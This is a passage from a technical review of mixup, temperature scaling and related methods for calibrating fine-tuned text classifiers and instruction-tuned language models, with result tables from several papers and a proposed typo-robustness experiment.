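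The positive result is for a variant called d-Mixup, which mixes d + 1 nearby examples at once, where d is the number of input dimensions. Mixtures from both overlapping classes fall throughout the region they share, so the network learns to give both classes a substantial probability there. The error then stays below a fixed limit, however much the classes overlap. This proof also assumes that classes without overlap are far apart, that the mixtures cover nearly all the space occupied by real data, and that they represent the overlapping classes in a balanced way. In one dimension, d-Mixup is ordinary mixup restricted to nearby pairs. For BERT's final vector of 768 numbers, each mixture would need to combine 769 texts. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that two examples are enough for neural networks in practice.

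The experiments give weaker support than the proofs. The researchers trained image networks to zero training error without weight decay or other regularization, and created overlap by switching labels between pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10 with no switched labels, ECE was 23.2% for the plain network and 22.6% after temperature scaling, compared with 7.1% for mixup and 6.7% for mixup with temperature scaling. This comparison is fair because it includes both networks with and without scaling, and it clearly favors mixup.

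But the temperatures can't have been close to optimal. A very large T gives every class the same probability, which with ten classes makes the cross-entropy log 10, or 2.30. A well-fitted temperature should not do much worse than that. With half the CIFAR-10 labels switched, the scaled plain network had a test cross-entropy of 5.95. It did worse than equal probabilities in 8 of the 12 settings, including two with synthetic data. In all nine image settings, scaling lowered its cross-entropy by about 9%, roughly what T = 1.1 would do for a very overconfident network. The fitting procedure probably stopped too early, so the experiments don't show that a well-fitted temperature fails.

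### Which result applies to text?

Text classes often overlap. For example, 20 Newsgroups has separate groups for PC and Mac hardware, and many messages could belong to either. The other assumptions hold less often. Desai and Durrett fine-tune BERT on SNLI for at most three epochs, which is probably too few to fit every example by a wide margin. The proof also concerns large numbers of classes, and SNLI has only three. With two classes, as in Quora question pairs, the problem in the example disappears because an even split is correct where the classes overlap.

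The closest match is a small dataset with many classes and long training, such as the Web of Science articles that Kong and colleagues used. Their dataset covers 134 scientific fields with about 170 training texts each, and they trained for up to ten epochs. The table gives their ECE for BERT on text from the training classes. It includes only three of the four models needed for a fair comparison, because none of the training methods was combined with temperature scaling.

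| Method | 15 newsgroups | 20 newsgroups | 100 scientific fields | 134 scientific fields | 8 question topics | 10 question topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 9.24% | 11.61% | 6.81% | 6.74% | 10.11% | 10.54% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42% | 8.17% | 3.63% | 4.43% | 5.18% | 4.24% |
| Embedding mixing | 5.98% | 9.02% | 4.72% | 4.21% | 4.60% | 5.18% |
| Final-vector mixing | 5.04% | 7.78% | 6.48% | 6.68% | 7.01% | 6.07% |
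| Label smoothing | 4.35% | 6.15% | 4.35% | 4.67% | 4.89% | 3.61% |
| Confidence penalty | 7.16% | 6.10% | 3.74% | 3.35% | 3.42% | 2.96% |
| On- and off-manifold terms | 3.69% | 4.43% | 3.24% | 3.04% | 3.03% | 3.42% |

Embedding mixing beat temperature scaling on two of the six datasets, and final-vector mixing beat it on one. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty, which need no second example, each beat it on four. Kong and colleagues' own method beat it on all six, by the most on 20 Newsgroups. Accuracy differed by less than a point between methods, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The number of classes doesn't seem to matter much either, since embedding mixing was slightly better than temperature scaling with 134 fields but worse with 100.

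Temperature scaling did unusually badly on 20 Newsgroups, where it left an ECE of 8.17%, and the data split may be partly responsible. The numbers of texts match the standard version of the collection, in which the test messages are later than the training messages. Kong and colleagues took their held-out data from the earlier messages, which are probably easier for the classifier. The test set would then have a mild domain shift, and a temperature fitted on the held-out data would be too low for it.

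If anything, the tuning favoured the competing methods, because Kong and colleagues chose those methods' settings separately for each dataset, by ECE on held-out data, but used the same settings for their own method throughout. They describe their method's advantage as statistically significant but give the threshold as 0.5, presumably meaning 0.05. With five runs, the two-sided version of their test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so only a one-sided test could have met a 0.05 threshold.

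They also tested whether low confidence identifies the classifier's mistakes, using the same score as for unseen classes. On 15 newsgroups, the score rose from 2.30 to 6.08 with temperature scaling, to 4.99 with embedding mixing and to 9.10 with their own method, which scored highest on all six datasets. But the score again favours methods that lower confidence in general.

### All four models on BERT

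Park and Caragea's paper on AUM and saliency gives the full comparison, on three in-domain and three out-of-domain datasets. The results for plain BERT come from Desai and Durrett. "Guided mixup" is Park and Caragea's method without label smoothing.

| Model | SNLI | Quora pairs | SWAG | MNLI (new) | TwitterPPDB (new) | HellaSWAG (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.54% | 2.71% | 2.49% | 7.09% | 8.51% | 12.62% |
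| Plain, scaled | 1.14% | 0.97% | 0.85% | 3.61% | 7.15% | 12.83% |
| Embedding mixing | 7.73% | 9.04% | 7.08% | 19.51% | 11.70% | 10.93% |
| Embedding mixing, scaled | 3.18% | 3.36% | 2.08% | 3.56% | 5.03% | 4.24% |
| Final-vector mixing | 3.17% | 8.55% | 5.18% | 12.92% | 12.10% | 9.82% |
| Final-vector mixing, scaled | 1.77% | 6.11% | 1.09% | 2.34% | 7.98% | 5.12% |
| Guided mixup | 1.29% | 2.05% | 2.01% | 2.73% | 5.69% | 5.49% |
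| Guided mixup, scaled | 0.77% | 1.02% | 0.81% | 3.50% | 3.16% | 4.11% |

In domain, plain BERT with temperature scaling had lower ECE than guided mixup without it on all three tasks. When both were scaled, their ECE was nearly equal. After scaling, both kinds of random mixing did worse than plain fine-tuning on every task, for both BERT and RoBERTa. These 12 comparisons all agree with Wang and colleagues' results on images, so their account seems to fit fine-tuned text classifiers better than Chidambaram and Ge's, at least in domain.

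On all three out-of-domain datasets, guided mixup without temperature scaling had lower ECE than plain BERT with it. The difference was small on MNLI and more than seven points on HellaSWAG. The temperature fitted on SWAG was close to 1, so it left plain BERT's overconfidence on HellaSWAG almost unchanged.

Temperature scaling also removed most of the difference in ECE between guided mixup and ordinary mixup on new sources. On MNLI, scaling lowered embedding mixing's ECE from 19.51% to 3.56%, almost the same as guided mixup's after scaling. The two methods' scaled ECEs were also nearly equal on HellaSWAG, and guided mixup's was clearly lower only on TwitterPPDB. Guided mixup was still more accurate, with 73.5% on MNLI against 69.2% for embedding mixing.

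RoBERTa's results are similar. Guided mixup with label smoothing but no temperature scaling had lower ECE than plain RoBERTa with temperature scaling on all three new sources, though only barely on MNLI. On the original sources, the temperature-scaled model had lower ECE on all three tasks, below 0.9% on each.

### How reliable is the advantage under domain shift?

Each figure is an average of five runs, and the runs varied a lot. On MNLI, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for guided mixup and 1.7 for plain BERT with temperature scaling, so the difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. The advantages on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG are larger relative to the variation.

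HellaSWAG is also a poor test, because BERT was only about 34% accurate on it, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so any method that lowers confidence enough will do well there. Label smoothing alone reached an ECE of 5.73% with BERT, close to guided mixup's 5.49%, and came within about a point of guided mixup on MNLI and TwitterPPDB. But label smoothing raised ECE to between 6% and 10% on the original sources and lowered accuracy on SWAG from 79.4% to 74.9%.

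The baseline for final-vector mixing adds to the doubt because Park and Caragea's two papers report different accuracy and ECE for it on all six test sets.

| Test data | ECE, saliency paper | ECE, TDMixUp paper | Accuracy, saliency paper | Accuracy, TDMixUp paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3.17% | 1.51% | 86.40% | 89.45% |
| Quora pairs | 8.55% | 3.02% | 89.37% | 89.93% |
| SWAG | 5.18% | 4.12% | 76.96% | 78.26% |
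| MNLI | 12.92% | 8.06% | 66.61% | 73.22% |
| TwitterPPDB | 12.10% | 7.68% | 86.51% | 87.58% |
| HellaSWAG | 9.82% | 13.56% | 34.57% | 34.86% |

The results for embedding mixing are identical in the two papers, so only one baseline changed. Its accuracy on MNLI differs by 6.6 points, far more than the variation between runs, which suggests that it was trained differently. The saliency paper's version is worse on five of the six test sets, and the comparison with temperature scaling uses that version. A better-trained baseline might have come closer to guided mixup.

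The embedding-mixing results are also odd, because soft labels should lower confidence, but this model was probably more overconfident than plain BERT. With an accuracy of 33% on HellaSWAG, it could be underconfident by at most 8 points, which can't explain an ECE of 10.9%. Temperature scaling lowered that ECE, which suggests a temperature above 1 and therefore overconfidence on SWAG too. Kong and colleagues found that embedding mixing lowered ECE on all six of their datasets. The two groups trained on very different amounts of data, but that doesn't explain why mixup would raise confidence.

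Park and Caragea mention using development datasets to fit the temperatures, but they don't say whether these came from the original or the new source. Scaling raised guided mixup's ECE on MNLI from 2.73% to 3.50%, which would be unlikely if they had fitted the temperature on MNLI. They probably used the original source for every model, as a fair comparison requires.

The TDMixUp paper did not test temperature scaling, but it used the same test sets, so its results can be compared with those of scaled plain BERT. TDMixUp had higher ECE on all three original sources and lower ECE on all three new ones. On HellaSWAG, its advantage was smaller than that of the saliency method, at 9.45% against 12.83%. In the same paper's rerun of Kong and colleagues' method, the method was worse calibrated than scaled plain BERT on all six test sets, although it had beaten temperature scaling on all six datasets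 in the original experiments. But the rerun may have covered only part of the method, and plain BERT was better calibrated to begin with.

### Preserving pretrained features

Training methods other than mixup may also help on new sources. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) argue in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* that fine-tuning makes RoBERTa forget useful features it learned in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model was fairly well calibrated at its original task of predicting hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven datasets, including tweets. But when they fine-tuned it on Quora question pairs, its average confidence on unrelated Wikipedia text rose to nearly 100% within three epochs, higher than on the question pairs.

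Their method continues the original training task during fine-tuning:

loss = classification loss + α × hidden-word loss + β × length of the feature vector

Here α and β are fixed weights, and this α is unrelated to mixup. One version hides words in the task's own texts. The other hides words in Wikipedia text and trains the model to match the predictions that RoBERTa made before fine-tuning. The table compares both versions with guided mixup, all without temperature scaling. The last row gives Desai and Durrett's temperature-scaled results for reference.

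| RoBERTa | SNLI | Quora pairs | SWAG | MNLI (new) | TwitterPPDB (new) | HellaSWAG (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, He and colleagues' run | 2.21% | 2.44% | 1.38% | 4.06% | 10.09% | 8.80% |
| Guided mixup + label smoothing | 1.28% | 2.18% | 1.12% | 1.37% | 3.96% | 1.86% |
| Hidden words, task text | 0.67% | 0.57% | 0.91% | 1.26% | 6.49% | 7.64% |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia | 1.09% | 0.91% | 1.94% | 1.20% | 1.27% | 5.23% |
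| Hidden words, Wikipedia + label smoothing | 1.48% | 0.77% | 1.20% | 1.90% | 2.21% | 1.62% |
| Plain, scaled | 0.84% | 0.88% | 0.76% | 1.46% | 7.86% | 11.22% |

On every test set, at least one hidden-word version beat guided mixup, but no single version beat it on all of them. With label smoothing, the Wikipedia version and guided mixup each did better on three test sets. The most striking result was the Wikipedia version's 1.27% calibration error on TwitterPPDB without label smoothing. For all the hidden-word versions in the table, accuracy stayed within a point of plain fine-tuning or rose slightly.

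The comparison favours the hidden-word method in one respect, because He and colleagues chose its settings using validation data from both the original and the new sources. They copied guided mixup's results from Park and Caragea, who don't appear to have used data from the new sources to choose settings. A practitioner with labelled examples from the new source could also fit a temperature to them, but He and colleagues didn't test this. Their method takes 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as guided mixup.

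They also tested faster ways of preserving pretrained features. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, took 60% to 75% of the usual training time. It lowered ECE on all three new sources, from 4.06% to 1.70% on MNLI and from 8.80% to 4.38% on HellaSWAG, but only to 8.55% on TwitterPPDB. On SWAG it raised ECE from 1.38% to 5.12%, and it lowered accuracy on the original sources by two to four points.

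### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mainly on where the text will come from and whether labelled examples from that source are available.

1. **Text from the training source.** Fine-tune without mixup, stop when held-out accuracy levels off, and fit a temperature on held-out data. This had an ECE of about 1% on SNLI, Quora pairs and SWAG. If ECE stays high, as on 20 Newsgroups, try label smoothing or a confidence penalty next, because they are cheap and beat temperature scaling more often than mixup did. The on- and off-manifold terms cost more but did best on small datasets.
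2. **A new source with some labelled examples.** Fit the temperature on those examples. A few hundred may be enough. BERT needed very different temperatures on SWAG and HellaSWAG, so using the right source can matter more than the training method.
3. **A new source without labelled examples.** Train a plain model and one with guided mixup or the hidden-word loss, and scale both on the original source. Then compare accuracy and ECE on labelled text from some third source. If there is no such text, scaled guided mixup is a reasonable bet when the extra training is affordable. For BERT, it matched scaled plain fine-tuning in domain and on MNLI, and did better on the other two new sources.
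4. **Text that may belong to no training class.** Don't rely on temperature scaling. Test a confidence penalty or the off-manifold term on examples from unseen classes.

Mixup should have to beat the plain model with temperature scaling in every case, and a lower ECE shouldn't count as an improvement if accuracy clearly drops.

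## Confidence on misspelled, reworded and adversarial text

Kong and colleagues, Park and Caragea, and Kim and colleagues wrote the main papers on mixup and calibration in text, but none of them measured calibration on perturbed inputs, which are texts altered without changing the correct label. Kim and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, but only in the training texts. A non-exhaustive search of preprints up to December 2026 found no ECE for any mixup-trained text model on typos, synonym swaps or attacks. The closest evidence is on the accuracy of text models under attack and the calibration of image networks on corrupted photographs.

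### How far a typo moves the input

Mixup trains a network to change its prediction gradually between examples, so a small displacement of the input should change the prediction only a little. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, made this argument precise before they proved their theorem on calibration. They proved for two classes that the mixup loss, in a close approximation, is at least as large as the loss under a worst-case attack of limited size. Training that lowers the mixup loss therefore also limits the loss under such attacks. If all inputs have the same length ‖x‖, the theorem covers attacks on an example up to a distance of

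|c| × α / (2α + 1) × ‖x‖

where c is the cosine of the angle between the input and the direction in which the logit changes fastest. With α = 1, the middle factor is 1/3. In a small network that they trained on 100 random points with ten dimensions, the smallest |c| was 0.06 and several were above 0.8. The distance was therefore about 2% of the input's length for the least protected point and more than 27% for the best protected ones.

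A typo can move a text far from the original in embedding space. BERT's vocabulary contains few misspellings, so its tokenizer splits most of them into shorter pieces. For example, it may split "dlul", a typo for "dull", into "dl" and "ul", whose embeddings need not be close to that of "dull". The extra piece also shifts every later word by one position.

Suppose a text has 25 tokens whose embeddings each have a length of 1.25, so the whole input has a length of 6.25. Replacing one token with another at a distance of 1 moves the input by 16% of its length. With α = 1, the theorem covers this only if |c| is at least 0.48, and cosines are probably much smaller in the 19,200 dimensions of this text than in ten. Inserting a token in the middle changes about 13 positions and moves the input by 58%, which overstates the damage because BERT can recognize a word that has moved by one position.

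The direction of a change to the input matters as well as its distance. Mixtures lie between training texts, while a misspelling may produce tokens that rarely occur in the training data. If mixup combines only the final vectors, the encoder never processes a mixture, so it isn't directly trained to respond smoothly to a changed word. The theorem also covers only linear models and simple fully connected networks, and it bounds the loss, not the gap between confidence and accuracy.

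Results on images fit the theorem's restriction to small attacks. In the original mixup paper, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that mixup made an ImageNet network 2.7 times as robust, measured by error rate, to an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that takes several steps defeated the network with or without mixup.

### Accuracy under synonym attacks

*Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest experiment on text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the film review datasets SST-2 and IMDB, and RoBERTa on AG News. They then attacked the models with PWWS and TextFooler, which replace words with synonyms, checking the model's output until its prediction flips. One defence was training on adversarial examples with their original labels. Another was mixup at layer 7, 9 or 12, applied either to all the token vectors or only to the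 start marker's vector. A third combined the two, so that mixup could pair ordinary texts with adversarial ones. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy under attack, using the start-marker version of mixup.

| Training method | SST-2, PWWS | SST-2, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, TextFooler | AG News, PWWS | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.39% | 5.44% | 28.07% | 6.35% | 47.50% | 25.53% |
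| Mixup | 31.52% | 8.29% | 41.39% | 22.34% | 45.13% | 22.63% |
| Adversarial examples | 25.26% | 9.67% | 24.80% | 12.50% | 66.97% | 44.61% |
| Both | 41.85% | 16.80% | 55.12% | 49.18% | 70.00% | 51.32% |

Mixup alone raised accuracy under attack in 16 of 20 comparisons across both models and both versions of mixup. Three of the four exceptions were on AG News. Adding mixup to adversarial examples helped in all 20, and accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about two points of plain fine-tuning. So mixup seems to make text classifiers harder to fool, especially when the training data contain attacked texts.

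Si and colleagues measured only accuracy and the share of words each attack had to replace, not confidence or calibration. Later work on defences also evaluates accuracy under attack. Examples include *SHIELD* (2020), which has mixup as a baseline, and *Adapters Mixup* (2024), which mixes the weights of small add-on modules instead of mixing training examples.

Their accuracy figures do set a lower limit on ECE. SST-2 has two classes, so confidence can't fall below 50%. Plain RoBERTa classified 5.4% of the reviews correctly under TextFooler, so its average confidence was at least 44 points too high. Even with the best defence in the table, it was at least 33 points too high. Good calibration is impossible here because the attack keeps searching until it finds an error, so ECE mostly measures how often the attack succeeds. Ordinary typos are a better test of calibration because nobody chooses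 them to make the model fail.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that extremely overconfident or underconfident text classifiers can look robust to adversarial attacks when they aren't. The attacks use changes in the model's probabilities to decide which words to replace, and these changes are a poor guide when they are tiny. Mixup changes confidence much less, so this effect probably explains little of its benefit, but Si and colleagues did not check.

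Another problem is that synonym attacks may change the correct label. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-substitution attacks on BERT in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They used human ratings and a probability calculation to estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning of the text. If an attack turns "a gripping film" into "a grasping film", it is no longer clear that a model should be confident in "positive", so an ECE based on the original label is a poor measure of the model's calibration.

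### Calibration on corrupted images

Two groups have measured for images what is missing for text, both using CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. These datasets contain the original test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths.

Wen and colleagues found that adding mixup to ensembles worsened calibration on clean images but improved it on corrupted ones. Mixup lowered BatchEnsemble's ECE from 12.9% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 19.1% to 8.8% on CIFAR-100-C. It also lowered the ECE of deep ensembles on both datasets. They explain that networks tend to become overconfident as corruption gets stronger, so the low confidence that mixup produces is no longer a problem. By this account, mixup helps because it partly offsets that overconfidence, and the network doesn't need to detect that an image is corrupted.

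Temperature scaling can test this explanation because it removes the general difference in confidence on clean images. Pinto and colleagues measured calibration error on corrupted images before and after scaling with a temperature fitted on clean ones, using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Corrupted images | Network | Plain | Mixup | Mixup + clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wide ResNet | 15.92% → 12.62% | 7.93% → 7.93% | 8.36% → 9.08% |
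| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 17.30% → 12.29% | 11.35% → 10.75% | 11.51% → 11.37% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wide ResNet | 17.38% → 9.94% | 16.54% → 10.45% | 10.49% → 7.93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50 | 25.17% → 19.76% | 21.52% → 12.63% | 13.68% → 11.47% |

Mixup had lower calibration error than plain training in all four rows before scaling and in three of four after it, so lower confidence in general can't fully explain the improvement. Better accuracy probably contributed, since mixup raised accuracy on the corrupted images by 3.3 to 5.1 points, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the first row, mixup's calibration error is the same before and after scaling even though the fitted temperature was 0.73, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

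Mixing doesn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted images. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports an ECE of 20.8% on CIFAR-10-C for NoisyMix, a variant of mixup that also adds noise. Also training on small worst-case shifts of the data reduced this to 7.8% with almost no change in accuracy. The paper also finds that stronger mixing can increase calibration error substantially.

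AugMix, which trains on blends of several altered copies of the same image and leaves the label unchanged, did better than mixup on these corruptions. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a deep ensemble with AugMix had an accuracy of 89.5% and an ECE of 3.3% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.3% and 8.0% for mixup. But Pinto and colleagues found that AugMix lost its lead in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, which contains newly collected photographs with no artificial corruption. They suggest that AugMix's training alterations have something in common with the artificial corruptions in the test.

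The counterpart for text would be to train on misspelled copies with their original labels. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tests training with typing noise on classifiers that choose among options written in words. This training raised accuracy on noisy text without reducing it on clean text. It is simpler than mixup and targets the problem directly, at least for the kinds of typo it includes.

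### Why one temperature isn't enough

A temperature fitted on clean text calibrates a model on perturbed text only if the perturbation lowers confidence and accuracy by similar amounts. Suppose a two-class model gives every prediction a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time on clean text, so the best temperature is 1. If typos lower accuracy to 70% but leave confidence unchanged, the model is overconfident by 20 points, which can't be detected from the clean data.

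| Test text | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% | 1.0 |
| A few typos | 85% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Many typos | 70% | 90% | 2.6 |

At T = 2.6, confidence on clean text would also fall to 70%, which is 20 points too low. Fitting the temperature on equal amounts of clean and heavily misspelled text gives a T of about 1.6 and a confidence of 80% on every prediction. The ECE on the combined data is then zero, but the model is underconfident by 10 points on the clean half and overconfident by 10 points on the misspelled half.

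The problem would disappear if the model's average confidence on misspelled text fell to 70% along with its accuracy, because T = 1 would then work for both clean and misspelled text. A useful training method would therefore have to make confidence follow accuracy. Lowering confidence on all inputs, or at every adversarial point as Kong and colleagues do, would not be enough.

Different kinds of edits affect a model's confidence differently. *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested models that find the answer to a question in a passage. After ordinary training, character edits made the models more uncertain than word edits or paraphrases did. After adversarial training, word edits caused the most high-confidence errors. A calibration temperature that works for text with typos may therefore be wrong for reworded text.

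A temperature fitted on clean text can still work well when the text is only slightly altered. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed apostrophes and accents from French texts or added keyboard typos, changing up to about a tenth of the words. They tested six language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice tasks, without fine-tuning or mixup. The heavier edits lowered accuracy by less than two points on average, and by at most four points for typos alone. A temperature fitted on the original texts lowered ECE on the altered ones for all six models, from 16.6% to 3.1% for the largest Gemma model. Automatic spelling correction recovered some of the lost accuracy and worked well with temperature scaling.

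An average can hide larger errors at particular confidence levels. Before scaling, one model tested by Yu and colleagues was right on 51% of the original texts but only 34% of the heavily altered ones when its confidence was around 46%. Such errors matter to anyone who acts only on predictions above a confidence threshold. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text to guarantee a certain accuracy among the accepted predictions, but the guarantee failed on text with ordinary typing noise. They also found that a single typo could change a decision to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.9999.

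### An experiment to settle the question

A small experiment could show whether mixup helps calibration on misspelled text. SST-2 would be a good dataset because its sentences are short, so a few typos can matter, and because results already exist on it for mixup's calibration and its accuracy under attack.

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa in three ways: plain, with label smoothing and with mixup. Five random starts for each makes 15 training runs.
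2. Make two misspelled copies of the test set, with typos in about 10% and 20% of the words. The second copy should keep all the typos in the first. Have people check a sample to confirm that the labels are still correct.
3. Fit one temperature per model on clean held-out text and use it for all three versions of the test set.
4. Report accuracy, average confidence and ECE separately for each version, before and after scaling.

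The main result would be the change in overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) from clean to misspelled text, measured after scaling. If overconfidence rises by 12 points for the plain model and only 5 for mixup, mixup has helped. If label smoothing does equally well, the benefit comes from soft labels, and mixing the texts adds nothing. If mixup is better only before scaling, it has only lowered confidence overall. With 1,821 test sentences and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is about one point, small enough to detect the seven-point difference in this example.

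Training a fourth group of models on misspelled text with the original labels would show whether mixup is worth using when this more direct method is available. Reworded text could come next, with people checking every label.

Adversarial attacks should be run last and generated separately for each model. Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 twice, with different random seeds. The first model had 19% accuracy on PWWS examples generated against it, while the second had 45% on the same examples. On new examples generated against the second model, its accuracy fell to 19%, so reusing the old ones would have made a change of random seed look like a successful defence.

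## Mixup when fine-tuning models that generate text

The mixup results for text described so far all come from models that choose from a fixed list of classes. Most large language models instead write their answers one token at a time, and developers fine-tune them on pairs of instructions and responses. Mixup can improve the quality of these answers, but almost nobody has measured its effect on calibration. This is difficult partly because a written answer has several kinds of confidence.

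### Confidence in a written answer

At each position, a generative model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3.1. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The label is the next token in the training response, so a response of 100 tokens supplies 100 labels.

"Confidence" can then mean at least three things:

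- **Token probability** is the probability of one token, given the text before it.
- **Answer probability** is the total probability of all the responses that give the same answer.
- **A stated percentage** is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. It has a 40% chance of writing "Canberra", 30% of writing "It's Canberra", 20% of writing "The capital is Canberra" and 10% of writing "Sydney". The answer probability of Canberra is 90%, but "Canberra" has only a 40% chance of being the first token. That 40% may be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of how the response begins, but it is far too low as confidence in the answer. Multiplying token probabilities makes the problem worse for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 97%, that exact response has a probability of about 5%, even if everything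 in it is true.

Calibrating one kind of confidence doesn't calibrate the others. Dividing every logit by 2 (a temperature of 2) changes the token probabilities but not their order, so a model that always writes the most probable token will still state its confidence as the same percentage. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common and so changes the answers. In that case, temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged only if it is used to score answers after the model has written them.

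Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of confidence on the same models. They asked each model to state its chance of answering a question correctly. In a separate prompt, they asked whether it could answer correctly, "Yes" or "No", and recorded the probability of "Yes". They also trained a probe, a small linear model that predicts success from the language model's hidden vectors. The table gives the mean squared error (0 is perfect) on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

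| Model | Stated percentage | Probability of "Yes" | Probe | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.274 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.313 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.467 | 0.601 | 0.031 | 0.311 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.189 | 0.600 | 0.026 | 0.301 |

For Qwen3-8B, both the stated percentage and the probability of "Yes" were worse than a random number. For Olmo, the probability of "Yes" was quite accurate, but the stated percentage was not. A correction fitted on labelled questions removed most of these differences and lowered all the errors for the first two kinds of confidence below 0.03.

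### How SFTMix mixes two responses

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SFTMix*, adapted mixup to training on instructions and responses. Their method resembles guided mixup for classifiers, which pairs examples by how easily a model learned them, but it measures difficulty by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the response's tokens)

If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 90%, it is 1.11. The method has five steps:

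1. Fine-tune a reference model in the ordinary way and save several checkpoints.
2. Compute the perplexity of each training response at every checkpoint. The response's "confidence" is minus the average.
3. Split the dataset into a confident half and an unconfident half.
4. Fine-tune a new model, pairing random examples from the two halves. At each position n, mix the final hidden vectors and the next-token labels.
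5. Add the loss on these mixtures, with a weight of 0.2, to the ordinary loss on all the original responses.

The mixing rule is

h′ₙ = λh₁ₙ + (1 − λ)h₂ₙ

y′ₙ = λy₁ₙ + (1 − λ)y₂ₙ

where h₁ₙ and h₂ₙ are the vectors from which the model predicts the nth token of each response, and y₁ₙ and y₂ₙ are one-hot labels for those tokens. Mixing stops at the end of the shorter response. If one response has 5 tokens and the other 200, only the first five positions are mixed, and the other 195 contribute only to the ordinary loss.

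Xiao and colleagues draw λ from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, so one response has more than 90% of the weight in about 41% of the mixtures. Only about 13% of the mixtures have a λ between 0.4 and 0.6.

Each prediction depends on the preceding text, so mixed hidden vectors can contaminate the context for later tokens, a problem that Chen and colleagues describe in their work on hiding private text. SFTMix avoids this by processing each response separately and mixing at the end of the network, so no mixed vector feeds into a later position.

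### One position with two unrelated words

Suppose the confident response corrects a sentence to "She goes to school", and the unconfident one suggests "Bright Basket" as the name of an online shop. Their second tokens are "goes" and "Basket". The table shows an even mixture, with invented logits and a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next token | Logit after "She" | Logit after "Bright" | Mixed logit | Predicted probability | Target |
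|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | 8 | 0 | 4 | 74% | 50% |
| went | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10% | 0% |
| Basket | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Market | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 6% | 0% |

No ordinary sentence could continue equally well with "goes" or "Basket", so training on the mixed label doesn't teach the model which words are plausible alternatives. The real uncertainty is between "goes" and "went" in the first response and between "Basket" and "Market" in the second, but the mixed label gives "went" and "Market" no probability.

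The target does train the model on how large its logits should be. As with final-vector mixing in classifiers, each mixed logit is the average of the two original ones. The mixture can give "goes" and "Basket" equal probability only if the logit for "goes" exceeds the one for "Basket" after "She" by as much as it falls below it after "Bright". Here the gaps are 8 and 4, so the loss pushes the logit for "goes" down and the logit for "Basket" up.

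The gradient pushes the logits of both responses in the same direction. If the logits could move freely, the lead of "goes" over "went" would shrink after "She", and the lead of "Basket" over "Market" would grow after "Bright". The model would become less confident in the response it was confident in and more confident in the other. "Basket" would also become slightly more likely after "She", where it makes no sense, but the ordinary loss has five times the weight and counteracts this.

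Xiao and colleagues show that the gradient of the mixed loss is not just a weighted sum of the gradients for the two original responses. This means that mixing changes training, but not that it makes training better.

### Better answers, but no calibration results

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with responses. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of 10, the score rose from 4.36 with ordinary training to 4.58 with SFTMix. It also rose in all six other combinations of model and dataset, including one with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. In 200 human comparisons, SFTMix won 42.5%, ordinary training won 26.5%, and the rest were ties.

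Llama's average accuracy on four sets of medical questions was 59.8% before training on medical instructions, 60.7% after ordinary training on them, and 62.1% after training on them with SFTMix. SFTMix therefore more than doubled the gain from fine-tuning.

The evidence that the split by confidence matters is less direct. Mixing higher-quality responses with lower-quality ones lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.54 to 5.45, which suggests that not every split works. But Xiao and colleagues don't report results for pairing responses at random from the whole dataset. That is the obvious comparison to make, because guided pairing had mixed results in classifiers.

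The SFTMix paper reports that SFTMix reduced the standard deviation of the confidence scores by 7%, and suggests that the method helps prevent overfitting on confident examples. The smaller spread fits the calculation above, in which mixing pulls the two halves together. It isn't evidence of better calibration, because calibration depends on how confidence compares with accuracy.

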